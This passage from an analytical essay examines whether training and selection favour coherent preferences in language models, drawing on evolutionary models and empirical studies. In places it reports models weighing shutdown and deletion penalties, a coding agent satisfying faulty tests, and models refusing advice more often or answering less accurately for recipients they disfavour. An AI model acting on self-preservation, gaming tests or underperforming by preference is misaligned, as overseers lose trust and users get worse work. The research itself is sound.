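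Both kinds of network had the same information, but reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of each attempt, and the best policy for a single attempt is the consistent one. Nobody copied or eliminated the networks themselves, so the poor scores are a calculation of how lineages with their policies would have fared. The training most similar to how developers reward language models therefore produced consistency, even though consistency would have been disastrous for a lineage.

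That consistency did not always last when the rewards changed. When the researchers then rewarded the task action every time, the reinforcement network without replay switched to always taking it, even where it had learned never to. The network with replay kept following the rule.

The prediction networks resemble pretraining, where the loss is also logarithmic. Suppose one token follows a passage 80 percent of the time and another follows it 20 percent of the time. If a model gives the first token probability p and the second 1 − p, its average loss is −(0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p)). This is the growth term with its sign reversed, and it is lowest at p = 0.8. Pretraining therefore favours matching the frequencies, without any lineage or shared fate. If four in five writers in some context would rather have a kayak than a horse, the loss favours a model that answers "kayak" four times in five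 over one that always does.

### Animals whose best choices form a circle

A stable preference cycle is a more serious inconsistency than random answers, but biologists have found models in which natural selection favours that too. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, worked out the best choices for an animal with limited energy reserves when only two of the options A, B and C are available. The animal should choose B over A when its reserves are at 38 units or below, and A over B otherwise. It should always choose C over B. It should choose C over A at reserves of up to 14, and A over C above that. With reserves between 15 and 38, it therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

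The cycle arises because C works as insurance against a run of bad luck. In a smaller, invented example, an animal has enough reserves for two days and must find food before they run out. Patch A has no predators but yields food on only 40 percent of days. At patch B, the animal has a 10 percent chance of being killed by a predator and, if it survives, an 80 percent chance of finding food. Patch C has the same risk of predation but always has food. The animal chooses between two of these patches, and the same two are available on both days.

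On the last day, the animal survives with probability 0.4 at A, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at B, and 0.9 at C. With two days left, it can try one patch and, if needed, use the better of the two on the last day. If A and B are open, going to A first gives a survival probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.832, and going to B first gives 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.72) ≈ 0.850. The same calculation applies to the other pairs.

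| Open patches | Best choice with two days left | Chance of survival | Chance after choosing the other patch first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | 0.850 | 0.832 |
| B and C | C | 0.900 | 0.882 |
| A and C | A | 0.940 | 0.900 |

Having patch C available makes A more attractive. An animal that can fall back on C can spend a day at A, the safe patch, first, while an animal that can fall back only on B should go there immediately. With one day of reserves left, there is no cycle, because C is better than B and B is better than A. With three days left, the animal has time to try A first whether the alternative is B or C, so there is again no cycle. Only intermediate reserves produce one, as in the published model.

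Time can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a later model by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, with the example of a developer who renovates and sells one house at a time. Suppose house A would earn $20,000 in two months and house B $50,000 in six. If a free month is worth $5,000 to the developer, B is the better purchase, because it leaves $20,000 after subtracting the value of the time, compared with $10,000 for A. If a lucrative house C is likely to come up for sale soon, a free month might be worth $8,000. A then leaves $4,000 and B only $2,000, so the prospect of C changes the better choice from B to A.

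Real animals often choose consistently. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists evidence of transitive choice in primates, birds, fish, bees and even slime moulds. In one experiment, male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, and their choices ranked all ten without a contradiction. If coin flips decided each of the 45 pairs, a ranking without contradictions would occur about once in ten million attempts.

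Where cycles of preference do appear, they need not be useful. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred a first odour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, at doses the researchers found by searching. They traced this to the way single sensory neurons respond to combinations of odours. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, give a general reason to expect such cases. Selection favours rules that perform well in the environment where they evolved, and those rules may do badly in a laboratory. The bad choices are then a side effect that was never selected for.

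### Whose choices are consistent?

The circular choices in the foraging example disappear if the options are whole plans rather than patches. Choosing A today with C as a fallback gives a 0.940 chance of survival, choosing C gives 0.900, and choosing A today with B as a fallback gives 0.832. A single ranking by chance of survival covers every plan, and the animal always takes the best one available. If all three patches stay open, it goes to A and then, if necessary, to C, so it never cycles among them.

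*The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post, makes the same reply in general terms. Someone who prefers A to B when more B is likely to be available later need not prefer A to B in all circumstances. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that an option's value depends on both its properties and the animal's state. This dependence is clear in a model but hard to test in a living animal. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017) argues that apparent violations favoured by selection can often be redescribed so that they break no rule of rationality.

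Such redescriptions can be too easy. *Intransitive Choices* (1996) acknowledges that redefining the options might remove many violations of transitivity, but models the context of the choice explicitly instead. If there are no limits on redescription, some utility function fits any behaviour, as Shah points out. The foraging example avoids this problem because each option's chance of survival does not depend on which option the animal chooses. An animal with two days' reserves that chose C over A would contradict the ranking, so the claim that it maximises its chance of survival could turn out to be false.

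For the AI model, the corresponding reply is that the lineage is the coherent agent. Each copy's choice looks random, but the lineage always divides its copies 80 to 20, as an investor who values the logarithm of wealth would divide a bet. This describes the winning lineage but doesn't explain why it won. A lineage that sends 95 percent of the time also behaves like such an investor, but one who wrongly believes that the environment rewards sending in 95 percent of generations. Both lineages are coherent, and the winner grows faster because its division suits the environment.

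Selection still favours one kind of consistency, a steady share of senders in the lineage, even though it disfavours uniformity among the lineage's copies. Suppose a lineage's share of senders switches at random between 65 and 95 percent, averaging 80. Its growth term is the average of −0.555 and −0.640, or about −0.597, compared with −0.500 for a lineage that holds steady at 80. Because the growth curve bends downwards, a share that fluctuates independently of the rewards always gives lower growth than a constant share with the same average.

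Asking a language model the same question ten times, as Mazeika and colleagues did for most pairs of options, is like asking ten copies once each. If the model reliably chooses the kayak 80 percent of the time, that rate is a consistent trait of the lineage, which their formula of average utilities plus random variation can represent. Counting cycles among single answers measures how often individual copies disagree. A model could therefore look erratic when judged by its single answers even if its choice rates are orderly.

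### Where AI development differs from the models

Providers can replace lost instances at little cost, so one bad round need not leave a lineage smaller in the next. Suppose a provider restores a fleet of 1,000 instances after every round in which at least one succeeds. A lineage that sends 95 percent of the time will almost certainly include some instances that withhold, so it survives as reliably as the matching lineage, which sends 80 percent of the time. Its instances also succeed 77 percent of the time instead of 68, so a filter that counted successes would favour it.

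Customers also judge instances separately. Brennan, Lo and Zhao show that if the rewarded action is the same for all copies in only half of generations, and varies independently between copies in the rest, the best share of senders rises from 80 to 88 percent. If it is the same for all copies in one generation in ten, the best share is 97 percent, and if it always varies independently, every copy should send. Some standards are shared, such as a platform rule that applies to every instance, but they accompany many independent judgments.

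Failure is usually not fatal either. If a copy that wrongly sends the document still leaves a tenth as many copies as a successful one, the best sending rate is 89 percent. If it leaves a fifth as many, always sending is best.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback often includes a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. This preserves some randomness, but how much depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier version sends half the time, and a reward model scores sending at 0.8 and withholding at 0.2. The standard formula multiplies the odds of sending by e^(0.6γ), where γ is the weight training gives to reward relative to the penalty. The model then sends 95 percent of the time at γ = 5 and 99.8 percent at γ = 10. It would match the environment, sending 80 percent of the time, only at γ ≈ 2.3, and nothing in the method leads developers to that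 value.

Variety among instances is dangerous when one instance's mistake can remove them all, as when a regulator withdraws a model after a single serious violation. If 100 instances each have an independent 1 percent chance of breaking a rule, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. *Alignment by Socialization* finds that only a policy of never breaking the rule is sure to avoid this, although such a policy fails if people turn out to reward the forbidden action.

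The model also leaves out agents that manipulate whoever judges them, and options such as asking the user for clarification. The paper leaves open whether language models match probabilities at all, and proposes an experiment on an open-weight model to find out.

The foraging models depend on options that remain available after the first choice. A language model answering isolated questions about kayaks and horses has no such options, so insurance cannot justify a cycle in its answers. An agent on a long programming job is more like a foraging animal, since it may sensibly try a risky method first if a reliable one will still be available before the deadline. Training on such jobs could teach it choices that look circular to anyone who compares the methods two at a time and ignores what else the agent could do next.

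## Comparisons across models

Theoretical models can favour consistent or inconsistent agents, depending on what they assume about losses and shared fates. Researchers have checked more directly by testing many existing language models and comparing each one's coherence with its general ability. In two of these comparisons, stronger models chose more coherently. A third found little coherence in any model, and a fourth found that variation between attempts sometimes accounts for a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes. But the researchers measured different properties, and the same answers can look more coherent by one measure and less coherent by another.

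### Fewer cycles in stronger models

Mazeika and colleagues measured ability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores had fewer preference cycles. The researchers also tested whether a single utility function could predict a model's choices. They estimated each outcome's average utility from some of the model's answers, then used the estimates to predict its choices in pairs they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. This result is more informative than a low cycle rate, because a cycle involves only three outcomes, while the estimated utilities have to fit choices across all 500 outcomes.

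They found a similar trend for uncertain outcomes, even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, they compared the value a model placed on "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the average value it placed on victories by particular candidates, weighted by how likely each was. The gap tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.68.

In another test, the researchers wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations that led to the same two possible endings with different probabilities. One start might lead to the good ending 70 percent of the time and the other only 20 percent. In larger models, the value placed on a starting situation was more consistent with the values placed on its possible endings. The fit became much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce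 the chance of a promotion. So these models' consistency depended partly on world knowledge, as we would expect if knowledge improves both test scores and coherence.

Wang and colleagues tested newer models, from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 12 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a published measure of general ability), to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which score 57. They used 200 Quora-style questions in ten categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of occupational tasks. To save money, they cut off the model's work on the GDPval tasks after 300 tokens, but they did not tell the model this before it chose.

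On the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's score on the Intelligence Index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. With 20 models, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.32 to −0.86, so the trend is probably real but could be weak or very strong. Six alternatives to the Index gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. One of them was release date, at −0.69, so newer models also had fewer cycles, and this trend was about as strong as the one with ability.

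### How much of the trend is less noise

A model does not need to acquire a ranking for its cycle rate to fall. Suppose it has one fixed ranking from the start but gives the wrong answer, by that ranking, in a share *e* of its comparisons, with each mistake independent of the others. For three options ranked A, B, C, there are two ways to produce a cycle. The model can get only the comparison of A with C wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)²*e*. Or it can get only that comparison right, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*). Together these give

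cycle rate = *e*(1 − *e*)

Random answers have an error rate of 50 percent, which gives the baseline cycle rate of one in four. The cycle rate is 9 percent at an error rate of 10 percent, and about 1 percent at an error rate of 1 percent. The decline in cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found could therefore come from models reading and answering the questions more reliably, with no change in the ranking behind the answers.

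Asking the same question repeatedly can help distinguish noise from a circular preference. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 70 percent of attempts, repetition will not remove the cycle, and no single ranking with random mistakes could have produced it. A model with a single ranking and a 30 percent error rate also gives many circular answers, but its majority choices become consistent as attempts increase. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in single choices, so their rates combine noise and circular preferences.

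They also measured the strength of a model's preferences as the average distance between 50 percent and its estimated chance of choosing one option over another. Strength rose with ability (the correlation was 0.51 for the Quora questions and 0.55 for the occupational tasks). This is not independent evidence of coherence, because we should expect cycles to fall whenever strength rises. A model that picks its preferred option 95 percent of the time will have fewer cycles than one with the same ranking that picks it 70 percent of the time.

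Cycle rates also depend on which options the researchers include. Nearly every model in the study strongly preferred one of the ten Quora categories, called leisure, whose questions the researchers wrote to draw out the kind of essay models produce when free to write anything. An option that always wins cannot be part of a cycle. If leisure questions won every comparison and the model chose at random in all the others, the 30 percent of triples that include a leisure question would contain no cycles, and the overall rate would be 17.5 percent instead of the 25 percent that entirely random choices would give.

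The list that Mazeika and colleagues used also has easy comparisons, since it includes both an asteroid striking the Earth and the gift of a kayak. But after an initial random batch of pairs, their procedure concentrated on pairs with similar estimated utilities, where a model is most likely to contradict itself. Easy comparisons lower the cycle rate and close ones raise it, so it makes little sense to compare one study's 1 percent with another study's rate. Comparing models that answered the same questions is safer.

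Even those comparisons become difficult when rates are very low. The Quora design has 20 groups of ten questions, and the researchers compared questions only within a group, which gives 2,400 triples per model. A cycle rate of 0.2 percent is about 5 circular triples, and a rate of 0.8 percent is about 19. On a logarithmic scale, those rates are as far apart as 5 percent and 20 percent, but a few answers could account for the difference.

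### Models that prefer the first option

Many models favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues measured this *position bias* on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where a 200-point advantage means winning about 76 percent of the time. On the occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, which multiplies the odds of choosing it by 257. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by 639 points.

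The researchers put the options in random order, so position bias acts like noise in the cycle count. Suppose three tasks are spaced 200 Elo points apart in a model's preferences and the model's answers are independent. With no position bias, about 10 percent of such triples are circular. This rises to about 14 percent with a bias of 200 points. With a bias of 964 points it is 25 percent, the same as for coin flips, because the random order decides almost every choice.

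When the researchers left out models with a bias of 200 points or more, 14 models remained, and the correlation between cycle rate and ability on the Quora questions weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, fell from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On the occupational tasks, the ordinary correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25, with a p-value of 0.42.

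Ability and coherence may still be related on the occupational tasks. With 13 models, the 95 percent confidence interval around −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the data are compatible with a trend as strong as the one on the Quora questions and with a weak trend in the opposite direction. Excluding the seven biased models also removed five of the eight models that scored below 25 on the Intelligence Index. The remaining models vary less in ability, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

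Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whether position bias or inconsistent preferences produced it. Mazeika and colleagues, however, argue that a model that always answers "A" may be expressing indifference, since a forced choice gives it no other way to do so. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. For many models, treating such answers as ties also made the estimated utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

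The example is persuasive for GPT-4o, whose position bias appeared only where options were close in value. The explanation is less certain for a model like Llama 3.3 70B, whose bias on the occupational tasks could override almost any preference between them. It might be indifferent between writing a property report and planning a factory schedule, or it might respond to long task descriptions without comparing them. To find out, researchers would need to gradually improve one of the tasks, as they did with the money, and see whether the bias disappears.

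The disagreement matters for selection because the explanations differ on whether answering "A" leaves a model worse off by its own preferences. It doesn't if the model answers "A" only when it is indifferent. But a model that answers "A" because it has not compared the options will sometimes choose one it would have rejected if it had compared them, and a filter could penalise that if the choice affected the model's score.

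Reasoning also reduces position bias. Some models write out intermediate steps before answering, either always or when a question seems to need it. On the occupational tasks, these models had an average bias of 101 points, compared with 417 for models that answered immediately. On the Quora questions, the averages were 94 and 230. Seven of the ten weaker models in the study answered without reasoning, compared with two of the ten stronger ones. Some of the trend in coherence may therefore come from reasoning, which would also raise the models' benchmark scores.

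### A test that found little coherence

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) ran a narrower test in *Beyond Mimicry*. They told a model to score as many points as possible in a game where it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In most versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, a period of shutdown or a risk of its weights being deleted. The penalty ranged from 0 (none) to 10. In another version, choosing 2 brought free time. They tested eight models on the six versions, for 48 combinations, and collected 50 answers at each of the 11 levels.

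If a model weighs points against penalties, it should choose 3 less often as the penalty grows. The researchers labelled a combination "adaptive" if the change was large, gradual and statistically significant, and "threshold-based" if the model instead switched sharply at some level or changed by a more moderate amount. They found one adaptive case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities, and four threshold-based ones. They classed another 17 combinations as weak trade-offs and the remaining 26 as showing none. They concluded that only 5 of the 48 combinations showed meaningful coherence. (The introduction gives a lower percentage than the abstract, but the table of results contains five.)

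This result is weaker evidence about coherence than it seems. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the model's behaviour was the same at every level. A model that always takes the three points has perfectly consistent preferences, and it is also following the prompt's instruction to maximise points in the obvious way. Mikaelson and colleagues were looking for signs that models care about their own welfare. A model that ignores a threat of shutdown shows no such sign, but ignoring the threat doesn't make its preferences incoherent.

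The classification also penalises noisy answers. A transition counts as gradual or as a sharp switch only if the share of answers choosing 3 never moves in the wrong direction from one level to the next. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing 3 falls steadily from 95 percent at level 0 to 5 percent at level 10. With only 50 answers per level, random variation would make the observed share rise at least once in more than two-thirds of experiments. The researchers would then label the transition "unstable" and the trade-off at most "weak". Some of their cases look like this, including GPT-4o's. Its share of threes varied by 90 percentage points as the restriction on its capabilities increased, and the difference between low and high levels was more than four times what the researchers' convention counts as large. They still classed this as a weak trade-off because the transition was irregular.

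The one adaptive case is also hard to interpret. The prompt for restricted capabilities defines 0 on its scale as no shutdown time and 10 as the longest shutdown imaginable, wording that belongs to another version of the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore have been weighing a shutdown, a loss of tools or both.

In a further experiment, the researchers told the models that they were playing the final round. A model that avoids penalties only to keep earning points should then stop avoiding them. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that it had been protecting future points, because the researchers collected only 10 answers per level, a fifth as many as before. The estimated slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and with so few answers, even the original slope would have had a p-value of about 0.06. Gemini 2.5 Pro's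 responses hardly changed, which suggests that it wasn't avoiding penalties just to protect future points.

Newer models were not always more responsive in this game. GPT-4o reacted to all six versions, while GPT-5 reacted clearly to only three. Gemini 1.5 Pro reacted to none, but its successor reacted to all six. Eight models are too few to establish a trend. Responsiveness to imaginary penalties may depend mostly on what each developer trained its models to say about shutdown and deletion.

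Wang and colleagues cite *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026), which also examined revealed preferences and found only moderate internal coherence. Wang and colleagues' own data are mixed. Models agreed strongly about which categories of question they preferred, but the order of the options often determined their individual choices.

### Mistakes that differ between attempts

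Hägele and colleagues studied consistency in a model's mistakes rather than in its preferences. They gave models science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, programming problems from SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. They calculated error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from differences between attempts. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of a problem's automated tests each attempt passed. Failing the same test on every attempt counts as bias, and failing different tests on different attempts counts as variance.

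Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Difficult questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with more reasoning.

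This doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model less consistent. An attempt may be long because the model made a mistake and tried different ways to recover. When the researchers instead increased the reasoning budget, which sets how much a model may reason, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers tested several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer mistakes in every group. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

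Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise with model size even as variance falls, provided that bias falls faster. Suppose that both follow power laws, and that each tenfold increase in size cuts the bias part of the error by three-quarters and the variance part by half. If a small model has a bias part of 0.20 and a variance part of 0.10, its error-incoherence is 0.33. A model ten times larger has 0.05 of each, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. A model a hundred times larger than the first has an error-incoherence of 0.67, but its variance part is only 0.025. The larger models are more consistent from one attempt to the next, although inconsistency makes up a larger share of their remaining error.

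The researchers also built an artificial example in which they knew the correct goal exactly. They trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that repeatedly moves a point downhill until it reaches the lowest place on a surface. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl, 50 times more sharply curved in its steepest direction than in its shallowest. The optimiser produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. The researchers wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits and trained each network to predict the next digit, as a language model predicts the next token.

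Hägele and colleagues then let each network generate its own path from a new starting point, with each predicted step determining the next position. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error came from differences between paths. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right destination faster than they learned to follow a long path to it.

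The training procedure may explain part of this result. It rewarded the networks for predicting each step correctly from a position on the optimiser's own path. It never scored where a network's own path ended, so it could not directly correct small mistakes that accumulated over thousands of steps. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the final position would select against wandering whenever it led to a worse result. The experiment is therefore better evidence about imitation than about agents trained on the outcomes of long tasks.

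Hägele and colleagues give a more general reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its current state determines what it does next, and only a vanishingly small fraction of possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. But systems that write grammatical English or prove theorems are also vanishingly rare, and training still produces them. The rarity of a property matters only if training searches without guidance. We need to know how strongly the reward depends on coherence, and how easily changes to the weights can produce it.

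These results may not hold where the training objective is wrong. The researchers believe the objectives behind their tasks did not meaningfully differ from what people wanted, but they worry that in other settings, bias from badly specified objectives would come to dominate as models improve. For example, a coding agent that learns to satisfy faulty tests might make the same bad change in every attempt, so its error-incoherence would be close to zero.

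They also report a survey in which separate groups of people ranked animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models by intelligence or by coherence. The entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be the ones that another group considered less coherent. These rankings are opinions, though, and people may notice more inconsistencies in a complicated organisation than in an ant because they know more about what the organisation is trying to do.

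### The same answers, scored in opposite ways

Cycle rates and error-incoherence can move in opposite directions even when both are calculated from the same answers. Suppose a model sees pairs of cities and has to name the larger one. It is right with probability *c* on every pair, and its mistakes are independent. If we treat each answer as ranking one city above the other and count the cycles, the formula above with *e* = 1 − *c* gives a cycle rate of *c*(1 − *c*).

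We can also calculate error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues use several formulas for this, which they report give qualitatively similar results, and the simplest here is the Brier score. It writes the correct answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), and measures error as the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one. A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2, so the average error is 2(1 − *c*). The model's average answer is (*c*, 1 − *c*), which lies at a squared distance of 2(1 − *c*)² from the correct answer. This is the bias part. The rest is variance:

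2(1 − *c*) − 2(1 − *c*)² = 2*c*(1 − *c*)

For this model, dividing the variance by the average error gives an error-incoherence of exactly *c*, the share of questions it answers correctly.

| Right answers | Circular triples | Average error | Variance part | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 16% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
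| 99% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

As the model improves, its cycle rate falls from 25 to 1 percent while its error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.99. We might say that it has become much more coherent by the first measure and almost completely incoherent by the second. The variance in the table is exactly twice the cycle rate, so it falls in proportion. Error-incoherence rises because it is the variance divided by the error, which shrinks even faster.

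Error-incoherence can also fall as a model improves if the model has some firm misconceptions. If a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong every time and answers each of the other 90 correctly 90 percent of the time, its error-incoherence is about 0.43. If a larger model has the same 10 misconceptions but answers the other questions correctly 99 percent of the time, almost all the remaining error comes from the misconceptions, and error-incoherence falls to 0.08. This may be why larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. The models could already answer most of them, so the remaining mistakes may have been ones they made every time.

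The game in *Beyond Mimicry* measures yet another property. A model that always takes three points has no cycles among the options and no variance, but *Beyond Mimicry* classifies it as having no coherent trade-off. A model can have a low cycle rate, low error-incoherence and a smooth response to penalties, but none of these implies the others.

### What the correlations exclude

Coherence may cause competence, share a cause with it, form part of the score, or accompany competence while lowering performance. A positive correlation between coherence and ability is compatible with all four. The correlations do count against some simpler possibilities. If coherence had nothing to do with what makes models more capable, we would not expect correlations as strong as −0.67 among 20 models. If the filters penalised coherence enough to outweigh its association with competence, we would expect stronger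 models to have more cycles, but they have fewer. This kind of comparison would not detect a mild penalty, however.

None of these studies measured selection directly. Wang and colleagues compared two traits, ability and coherence, but did not record which models developers kept or customers continued to use, so they estimated only the correlation between the traits. That correlation is just one of the quantities needed to calculate a selection gradient. They say they are not claiming that any measure of ability causes the trends they found.

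Some details favour a common cause. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences and also agreed more with each other about what to prefer, and they suggest that overlapping pretraining data is responsible. Wang and colleagues found a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models' preferences over the ten categories of question. Selection for consistency alone would not produce this agreement, because any ranking without cycles would do equally well. The obvious candidates for the source of the agreement are the models' shared data and similar training. Still, a model could have learned its ranking from its data and then become more consistent because consistency improved its performance, so agreement between models does not settle whether consistency was selected for.

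The measures of ability and coherence may also overlap. Both MMLU and the preference test require a model to answer with a letter. A model that picks "A" whenever it is unsure will lose marks on MMLU and will also look indecisive when researchers reverse the order of two outcomes. A model that misreads options or ignores the required format will do badly on both tests. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

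Treating models as separate data points also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues list 33 models used for most experiments, more than the 23 they report for the main comparison. The list includes seven sizes of Qwen1.5, seven of Qwen2.5 and nine Llama models. Models in a family share much of their data and training, so seven of them provide fewer than seven independent observations. Biologists face the same problem when they compare species, because related species inherit traits from common ancestors. Comparisons within one family hold the training recipe roughly constant, but size then becomes a common cause of ability and coherence, and we cannot separate its effect from that of ability.

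Developers have since released more capable models than any in these studies. If the trend continues, newer models will have very few cycles on such tests, and the tests will become less useful for comparing them. A test with more closely matched options would leave more room for differences. Researchers could also vary how much a single model reasons before choosing. This would show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning, because the weights, training data and release date would stay the same.

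### Consistency and wealth in people

Research on human decision-making comes closer to measuring selection, because it can compare people's consistency with their success. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave more than a thousand Dutch adults 25 decisions each. In each decision, a participant divided money between two accounts, knowing that the experiment would pay out only one and that both were equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts changed between decisions, so giving up one euro in the first account might add two euros to the second, or only half a euro.

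In this experiment, a participant contradicts herself if she chooses one division of money when she could have afforded another, then later chooses the second when she could have afforded the first. The researchers measured how serious these contradictions were by calculating how much they would have to shrink a participant's budgets to remove them all. A score of 1 means no contradictions. The average score was about 0.88, so they would have had to shrink budgets by about 12 percent on average.

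Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had, on average, 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, holding income, education, age and other characteristics constant. This resembles a selection gradient, with wealth in place of reproductive success.

The study did not manipulate consistency, so its link with wealth may not be causal. People who are careful with money may also be careful in experiments, which could explain both their wealth and their scores. Wealthier people may also have more experience with investments, which resemble the experiment's choices. Controlling for income and education removes some alternative explanations, but only those the researchers measured.

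The consistency score has an advantage over a cycle count because it reflects how much someone loses through inconsistent choices. Someone who chooses in a circle among three almost equally good options loses very little, while someone who does so among very different options can lose a lot, but a cycle count gives them the same score. For language models, researchers could use the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues estimated to weight each cycle by the differences in utility between its options. This would be a better guide to what a filter might respond to, since training has almost nothing to correct when the options in a cycle are nearly equal.

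A comparable study of AI would need a measure of success separate from the benchmarks. Customers' continued use of a model is one candidate, although price and marketing affect it too. Developers have better data about their own checkpoints. They already know each checkpoint's benchmark scores and whether they kept it, so they would only need to test how coherent its choices are.

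## Whether a model's preferences affect its work

Suppose two coding models write exactly the same programs, but one has consistent preferences among kayaks, horses and sums of money, and the other has circular ones. A developer who scores only the programs gives both models the same marks, so training on those marks cannot favour the consistent model. The same is true of any trait that never changes scored behaviour. Such a trait can still spread alongside traits that are selected for, and a developer could select for it by testing for it directly. But if coherent preferences don't affect performance on the tasks that developers score, coherence must correlate with ability for some reason other than improving the scores.

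Three claims about a model's preference are easy to confuse: that it exists, meaning the model makes the same choice when researchers ask in different ways; that it predicts what the model does elsewhere; and that it changes how well the model performs a task. Only the third affects the scores of a filter that measures performance. Even that does not establish selection for coherence, because a model might work harder for a charity it likes even if its preferences among other charities are circular.

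A preference that changes performance may also be a handicap in training. Suppose one assistant succeeds at 90 percent of its jobs whoever benefits, while another succeeds at 90 percent when it likes the beneficiary and 80 percent when it doesn't. Training on success favours the first. Both may rank the beneficiaries identically, so this selection would remove the ranking's influence on effort without changing the ranking.

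### Advice follows preferences more closely than accuracy does

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested all three claims on five unnamed leading models. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 donation recipients, five times per pair, and turned the choices into a ranking. In separate queries, they asked it to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model. The models therefore have preferences, at least in the sense that two ways of asking give nearly the same answer.

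A model's preferences also predict its advice. When the researchers asked which of two recipients a user should donate to, the models' recommendations had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with their preferences. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. But asking a model which organisation it prefers is similar to asking it which one a user should support. The prompt also told the model that the decision was subjective, which the researchers acknowledge may have given it permission to use its own preferences.

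Refusals are less direct evidence of the same influence. Models often declined to recommend a donation, so the researchers repeated each question up to 100 times until they got an answer. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved recipients they liked less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83), though nobody had told them to treat the recipients differently.

Slama and colleagues tested performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said the user was in a competition where correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. On the larger set of 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One model showed a weak opposite tendency, and two showed no significant relationship.

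The differences in accuracy were small, even where the correlations were fairly strong. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of the questions correctly, and chance alone moves its score for each recipient by about 0.3 percentage points. If its preferences move the scores by about another quarter of a point, the correlation is around 0.64. With thousands of questions per recipient, researchers can detect an effect that would hardly change a benchmark result.

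On longer tasks, from the GAIA and Cybench benchmarks, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance. Small effects are hard to detect on such tasks because each attempt is expensive and is often scored only as a success or failure. Researchers would need about 1,600 attempts in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50 to 45 percent. Finding no effect on long tasks is therefore good evidence against large effects but weaker evidence against small ones.

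### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

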